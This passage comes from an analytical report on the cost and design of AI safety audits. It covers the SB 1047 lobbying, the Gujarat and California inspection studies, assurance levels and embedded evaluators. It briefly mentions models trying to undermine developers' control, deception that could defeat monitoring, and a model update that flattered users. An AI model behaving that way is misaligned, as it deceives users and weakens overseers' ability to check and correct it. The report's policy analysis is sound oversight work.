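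But OSHA's own consultant had also thought the limit infeasible, so lobbying does not fully explain the mistake. Hooker Chemical told OSHA that it could not run its plants under the original proposal of "no detectable level", and its representative predicted at least 50,000 job losses. OSHA then loosened the proposal slightly in response to industry's objections, according to the Center for Progressive Regulation's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Past Decisions*. Hooker's forecast was therefore never tested exactly.

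Acid rain is a more complicated example. Before Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Power companies could trade permits, and by early 1999 a permit to emit one ton sold for about $150. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes much of the saving to the earlier deregulation of railways, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. The forecasters had missed this change, which had little to do with the rule. But the permit price doesn't measure the total cost of compliance. Harrington and colleagues judged the forecast of total cost for the programme's first phase accurate, because power companies had spent heavily on equipment to clean their smoke.

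Companies' objections can also make a cost forecast look less accurate than it was. If the objections delay a rule for several years, engineers have time to find cheaper ways to comply, and the final cost may be far below what the companies would have paid at the start.

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, covers 34 newer comparisons and finds only a slight tendency to overestimate costs. Some forecasts were much too low, and the worst of these was for a requirement to use renewable fuel. In 2013 the price of the credits that companies used to comply exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%. Speculation probably explains part of that peak, but typical prices were also well above the estimate, partly because advanced fuels took longer to develop than the EPA assumed.

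The cost of Sarbanes-Oxley audits of financial controls, the closest precedent to an AI audit, was underestimated. A factory can lower its compliance costs by inventing a cleaner process, but much of the cost of proving compliance is staff time, which may be harder to reduce.

All of this evidence is thin. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of just 13 EPA rules. Most such studies also count only direct spending, leaving out managers' attention and the innovations that companies never attempt, which Harrington and colleagues describe as virtually impossible to attach to a single rule. One study of the steel industry estimated that each dollar of reported spending on pollution control raised total costs by up to $12, while a study of 11 industries put the figure at 80 cents. A record of inflated dollar forecasts is a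 reason to doubt large claims about money, but it is hardly relevant to the main worry about AI audits, which is that they will use up the attention of a few skilled researchers.

### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for dangers such as helping someone attack public infrastructure. The California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed it since February, and start-ups became more vocal a few months later, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote a letter against it that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns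 over California AI legislation*.

The campaign's best-known false claim was that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill required developers to make certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know to be false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had written to both investment firms in July to complain about their claims, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

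In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress still imagined developers facing a perjury investigation because an attacker had used their model to write a phishing email. It predicted that this threat would force developers to leave California. Legislators removed the criminal penalty in August. The change took away an argument against the bill but weakened it little, because civil penalties remained.

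The House Science Committee Democrats also got the bill wrong. They claimed that it would force developers to follow testing guidance from the standards body NIST that did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply on the bill's campaign site, pointed out that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had published relevant guidance in July. The Democrats made a much better argument in a letter to the speaker of California's Assembly, where they called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped". Many people who test models for a living would agree, though they might conclude that California should require more testing rather than less.

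Representative Zoe Lofgren made a prediction that is harder to judge, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and the prediction was never tested. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren noted that small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies release them openly. She predicted that bigger companies would stop if the law made the original developer liable for what others did with a model. Andreessen Horowitz likewise said the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (Fortune, 2024). Wiener called some of Lofgren's claims factually inaccurate in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and the campaign said the bill contained protections for open-source developers. Still, Lofgren described a plausible way for a rule to hurt companies it did not cover.

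The opposition looked broader than it was because the bill's opponents were partly relying on one another. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, describes how Nancy Pelosi cited the members of Congress when opposing the bill, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter. AI researchers were also divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supporting the bill and Fei-Fei Li opposing it.

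### Who supported the later laws

Several leading developers accepted the lighter laws that followed. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they met similar federal or European commitments. Both companies welcomed New York's RAISE Act that December while calling for a federal law. By the time Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, OpenAI had endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only Illinois requires an audit, so endorsing the shared framework did not amount to endorsing that requirement.

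In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI itself was endorsing that law's framework at the time. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

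Much of this money concerned federal pre-emption, in which Congress would override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on such laws in July 2025. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies can't be expected to follow 50 different sets of rules. That would be a serious burden, but MultiState describes the three frontier laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. The complaint will be stronger if later state laws differ more. A single federal law with equivalent duties would resolve it. Cancelling the state laws without a replacement would also save money, but it would remove the check they provide.

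In Europe, complaints about compliance burden changed the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, which came into force a year later, postponed the Act's high-risk rules and gave smaller companies simpler duties. The companies had a financial interest in delay, but they also had a good argument. The official bodies writing the technical standards were late, and a company cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard.

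### The accusation that big developers want regulation

Some critics make the opposite charge, that large developers support regulation because it shuts out smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Harrington and colleagues give du Pont as a possible example. The company may have accepted limits on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, because it owned patents on promising substitutes. If so, it had a selfish reason to support a rule that protected everyone.

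The American frontier laws would be a poor tool for shutting out start-ups, because they exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the expensive duties. The competitors that bear those costs are mostly other large companies. Anthropic has also proposed a lower computing threshold, which it expects would affect it more than most of its rivals. The accusation that large companies use these laws to shut out start-ups would be more plausible if legislators removed the revenue test, or if customers began to demand a certificate that only large companies could afford.

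A large developer might also support a weak law to prevent a strong one. This would explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed lighter rules, but so would a sincere belief that the lighter rules are better. Either motive would lead to the same behaviour until someone proposes a stricter law that is also well designed.

### How much a speaker's interest matters

Opposition to a rule is stronger evidence that the rule is bad when the speaker has a record of opposing bad rules much more often than good ones. Suppose half of all proposed rules are bad, and a trade group opposes 95% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. Its opposition raises the chance that a rule is bad only from 50% to 51%. If a safety researcher opposes 60% of bad rules and 10% of good ones, the researcher's opposition raises that chance to 86%.

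These invented figures cover only the trade group's opposition, not any reasons it gives. The group may still give a correct reason, and it probably knows more than the regulator about what compliance involves. People who dismiss everything it says would miss that information.

Some arguments about compliance burden also come from people who want AI developers to do more about safety, such as Holden Karnofsky and Miles Brundage. Both have interests at stake, since Karnofsky works for a developer and Brundage runs an institute that promotes audits. Brundage's warning about checkbox audits is more persuasive because it runs against his interest in promoting them.

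### Four tests for a burden claim

Readers can judge many of these claims without knowing the speaker's motives. They can check whether the speaker itemises the cost, whether the rule covers the companies it is said to hurt, whether the speaker proposes a cheaper way to check the same thing, and whether earlier forecasts came true. The table applies these tests to Y Combinator's claim about jail and to the complaint that Europe's high-risk rules burden small companies.

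| Test | SB 1047 could jail developers who fail to foresee misuse | Europe's high-risk rules burden small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised cost? | No, and the bill did not contain the penalty described | Yes, €193,000 to €330,000 to set up quality management from scratch |
| Covers those companies? | Very few, since the bill applied to models costing over $100 million to train | Yes, even a ten-person company selling hiring software |
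| Cheaper check of the same thing? | None in the claim itself | Yes, simpler technical documents that certifiers must accept |
| Earlier forecasts? | Untested, because of the veto | Mixed, since one estimate for the whole economy was about ten times too high |

The first claim fails. The second passes, although ACT, a trade group with an obvious interest, lobbied for the relief. The second claim's one weak result is a reason to distrust the largest totals, but not the cost figure for a particular small company.

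Each test can mislead when applied mechanically. The European estimate started from itemised costs and was still inflated. Lofgren's argument about open models would fail a strict version of the second test, even though a rule can hurt companies indirectly. A critic may offer no cheaper check because the thing isn't worth checking, as with 90-day password expiry.

The tests also work for claims that compliance takes time away from safety work. Anthropic's complaint about its three-month testing schedule does fairly well on them. The company named the work that suffered, the rule plainly covered its own staff, and the check stayed in place when testing became less frequent. An outsider could examine the claim further by comparing tests from before and after the change to see whether they became more thorough.

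## What makes an audit test safety and not paperwork?

In Gujarat, India, researchers changed who chose and paid factories' auditors and sent others to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors became far more honest, and the factories polluted less. In California, injuries fell at workplaces that received a random safety inspection. In both places, someone the company had not chosen visited the site, and a regulator could punish what they found. Leading AI developers have recently let outside evaluators into their offices, which makes it easier to examine daily practice, but the developers still choose the evaluators and can redact the evaluators' published reports.

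### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator still considered the reports too unreliable to use. A factory could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

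Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories. For a random half of them, they made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
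- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but measurements from the repeat visits put 59% over it. The auditors also reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, when only 19% were. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because it was cheaper to invent a number just inside the limit than to take a measurement.

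Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better firms. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. These risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories.

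Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without repeat visits might only pay auditors more for inventing numbers. Repeat visits would do less if factories could still choose an auditor known for leniency, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

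### Inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years. They found no significant effect on employment, payroll or sales. Among the inspected firms, 4.4% did not survive to the end of the study, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

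In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine explained why the researchers counted insurance claims instead of using employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often order companies to keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even as the workplace becomes safer. AI audits could have the same effect. If a developer reports more incidents after its first audit, its staff may just be recording incidents they previously left out.

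Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of that came from lower direct costs. The rest is based on a survey in which executives estimated the indirect costs of an injury, such as lost production.

The California study was not a true randomised trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew names at random and had to find comparison firms by matching. The U.S. Department of Labor's review therefore rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. A later study used a real lottery among 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the country. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that serious injuries fell by 4% at the workplaces that were chosen and inspected, a result that narrowly missed statistical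 significance. About a quarter of the workplaces that were not chosen were inspected within three years anyway, which would make the measured effect smaller. If the effect is real, an inspection costing $3,400 prevented 0.8 serious injuries on average, or one for every $4,250.

### What AI audits could copy

Neither study can show which feature mattered most, but Gujarat shows that some common safeguards are not enough. Auditors there invented readings while rotation, certification and the threat of losing a licence were all in force. Illinois forbids fees that depend on an AI audit's result, but it still lets the developer choose and pay the auditor.

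Repeat measurement may be the easiest feature to copy. If a second team repeated a randomly chosen fifth of an AI auditor's tests, and the auditor had invented ten results, the chance that the team would repeat none of those ten would be only 11% (0.8¹⁰).

A mismatch would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, because two honest teams can get different results from the same model if one is better at drawing out its abilities. Duflo and colleagues could also see that readings from many factories clustered suspiciously just under the limit. There are too few frontier developers for anyone to spot such a pattern.

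### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit report should include one of four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence the report deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with use of the model and a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
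| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results, skipped procedures | Hidden training runs, careful fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

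A company with only paper compliance could pass a level 1 audit, because the auditor takes its statements largely at face value. At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and ask staff how they made decisions, then compare the answers with the written policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Moving from level 1 to level 2 might cost $400,000 to $700,000, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

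An audit can also be accurate but miss important risks. Developers run many versions of their models, including some that only staff can use. An auditor might correctly find that the main public product is well protected but never look at an internal version with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant".

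### Conclusions that expire and tests that change

Under the same proposal, an audit's conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If the developer loosened a filter or let the model use a new tool, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the system again. Auditors would review each major release, and would review slow-changing things, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. Software would monitor settings that staff can change at any time.

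It is hard to decide which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus. If every small change cancelled an audit's conclusion, conclusions would lapse so often that people would start ignoring them. If only large changes counted, a developer could split a large change into several small ones. Comparing each version with the last one audited, as the FDA does for medical software, would prevent that.

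Brundage and colleagues would hold auditors to common criteria but let them choose their own tests and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. Developers would agree not to look at the auditors' test questions or train models on them. Auditors could hide distinctive markers in the questions so they could later check whether a developer had trained a model on them anyway.

An auditor who can choose the test can pick an easy one, or move the pass mark after seeing the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing pre-registration from science, in which researchers write down the question, the measure and the standard for success before they begin. An auditor can still follow up a surprise, as long as the report separates planned tests from unplanned ones.

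### Who would audit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of company accounts. The nonprofit would inspect auditors' work, withdraw accreditation from bad auditors and develop standards for the government to approve. A public website could list each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

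Financial auditors say that PCAOB inspectors have pushed them to produce more documentation. An AI overseer that mainly read audit files could do the same, and auditors would learn to write better files. In Gujarat, the people checking the auditors repeated measurements at the chimney. An AI overseer could likewise rerun a few of the auditor's tests on the model. This would take more work than reading a file but would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

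Even with an overseer, auditors would want to be rehired. Other industries limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%, but there may be too few frontier developers for a specialist firm to stay below that. At levels 3 and 4, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Developers could pay into a common fund like the one in Gujarat, and the overseer could assign the auditors. Assigning them purely at random might not work in such a small field, because each auditor would need the right expertise and no close ties to the developer.

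### GovAI's options for compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by GovAI, examines how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. It describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of such a review.

In the minimal version of an audit, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes. The company announces that a review took place, but it need not publish the result and does not commit to delaying anything if it fails the review. This is cheap and protects the company's secrets, but it would reveal very little about what staff do. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewing a framework's commitments could become box-ticking if they are vague enough.

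The more ambitious version adds a firm that specialises in testing AI, interviews with staff, and a list of specific checks based on the framework's promises. The company repeats the review every year, publishes the overall result and delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas. In the comprehensive version, reviewers also watch staff at work and test live systems. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two versions in their first review.

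They do not estimate prices, but they expect reviews to involve fees and take time from staff, managers and lawyers. Some of that burden stays the same however narrow the review is, so it could be too much for a small company. Reviewers can also leak secrets. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Delaying a release until the company complies encourages it to fix problems, but also to choose the quickest fix.

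Staff may also behave better when they know a review is coming. Homewood and colleagues suggest timing some reviews to coincide with major releases, so that people are most careful when the risk is highest. Unannounced visits, like those to American hospitals, would better show how staff normally work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from the evaluator METR "employee-like access", the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require some redactions.

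OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

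OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of partners, but said it did not meet Altman's commitment.

The case for embedding evaluators is that many dangers arise before a model is finished, but outsiders have usually tested the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model might cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on things that no test of the model can show, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

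Embedding evaluators also fits Maurice Chiodo's advice that auditors need people more than documents. An evaluator who sits beside an engineer might hear that a monitor has been off since Tuesday, even if nobody has written it down. But Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of reviewers or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

### Friends and redactions

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

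METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning, so these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement after a report it dislikes. In Gujarat, the same audit firms became more honest when factories could no longer choose them, which suggests that changing the terms of evaluation may help more than looking for evaluators with no connections. A legal right of access would make METR less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. The evaluators would still be just as friendly with Anthropic's staff, which is a reason to rotate them and require a gap before anyone moves between the two organisations.

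Redactions are a separate problem, which deeper access may make worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from an assessment METR published two weeks later, which was based on much deeper access. These are only two reviews, but the pattern makes sense because evaluators who see more secrets are likely to write more that the company will want to remove.

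METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers can then see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone outside the company could then judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing result.

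### One checklist item, rewritten

In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a reviewer might mark yes or no for whether the company maintains a procedure for the on-call engineer to escalate an incident. An auditor can answer by finding the document. To learn whether the procedure works, the auditor could instead do three things.

**An auditor can run an unannounced drill.** One evening, the auditor sends the on-call engineer a realistic but false report that a jailbreak filter has stopped working. Only one executive knows about the drill, and that executive makes sure nobody shuts down a real service. The auditor decides beforehand what counts as a pass, for example that someone with the power to suspend the model hears about the problem within an hour.

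The auditor interviews eight people separately, including engineers, managers and customer support workers, and asks each what they would do in a safety incident and who could order a suspension. If they name four different people, the staff do not know the company's procedure.

An auditor can test safety by picking ten problems from the past year and following each one from the first warning to the fix. The sample should come from all the warnings and complaints staff received, because the company's official list of problems leaves out anything staff wrongly dismissed.

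The costs below are made up, but they assume a day of anyone's time costs $2,000, which is roughly what the budget of Brundage's institute implies.

| Check | Time, auditors and staff together | Cost | How a company could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the document | 3 hours | $750 | Write it the week before |
| Unannounced drill | 5 days | $10,000 | Find out the date |
| Separate interviews | 3 days | $6,000 | Coach the staff |
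| Ten past incidents | 7 days | $14,000 | Keep problems out of every record |

Together, the three tests of practice cost $30,000, or 40 times as much as finding the document, but they are much harder to fake. Some of the cheating would even do good, because a company that coaches its staff on whom to call teaches them the procedure. Keeping problems out of every record is more dangerous than coaching, but it requires many people to stay silent, and the interviews might expose it.

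Testing all the items in a 100-item audit this way would cost $3 million, compared with $75,000 for checking documents. A sensible compromise would be to test five items in practice and check documents for the other 95, for about $220,000 in total. Those five should always include the most important items, with the rest chosen at random so that staff cannot predict which ones to prepare for.

A drill tests only one kind of emergency. A team could handle a broken filter well and still miss a slow, ambiguous problem like the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update, so the auditor should vary the scenario. One drill is also weak evidence. If staff mishandle a third of real alarms, they would still have about a 67% chance of passing one drill, but only about a 30% chance of passing three. Too many drills would teach staff to ignore alarms, as the operators at Longford did, so the auditor would have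 to get the rest of the evidence from past incidents.
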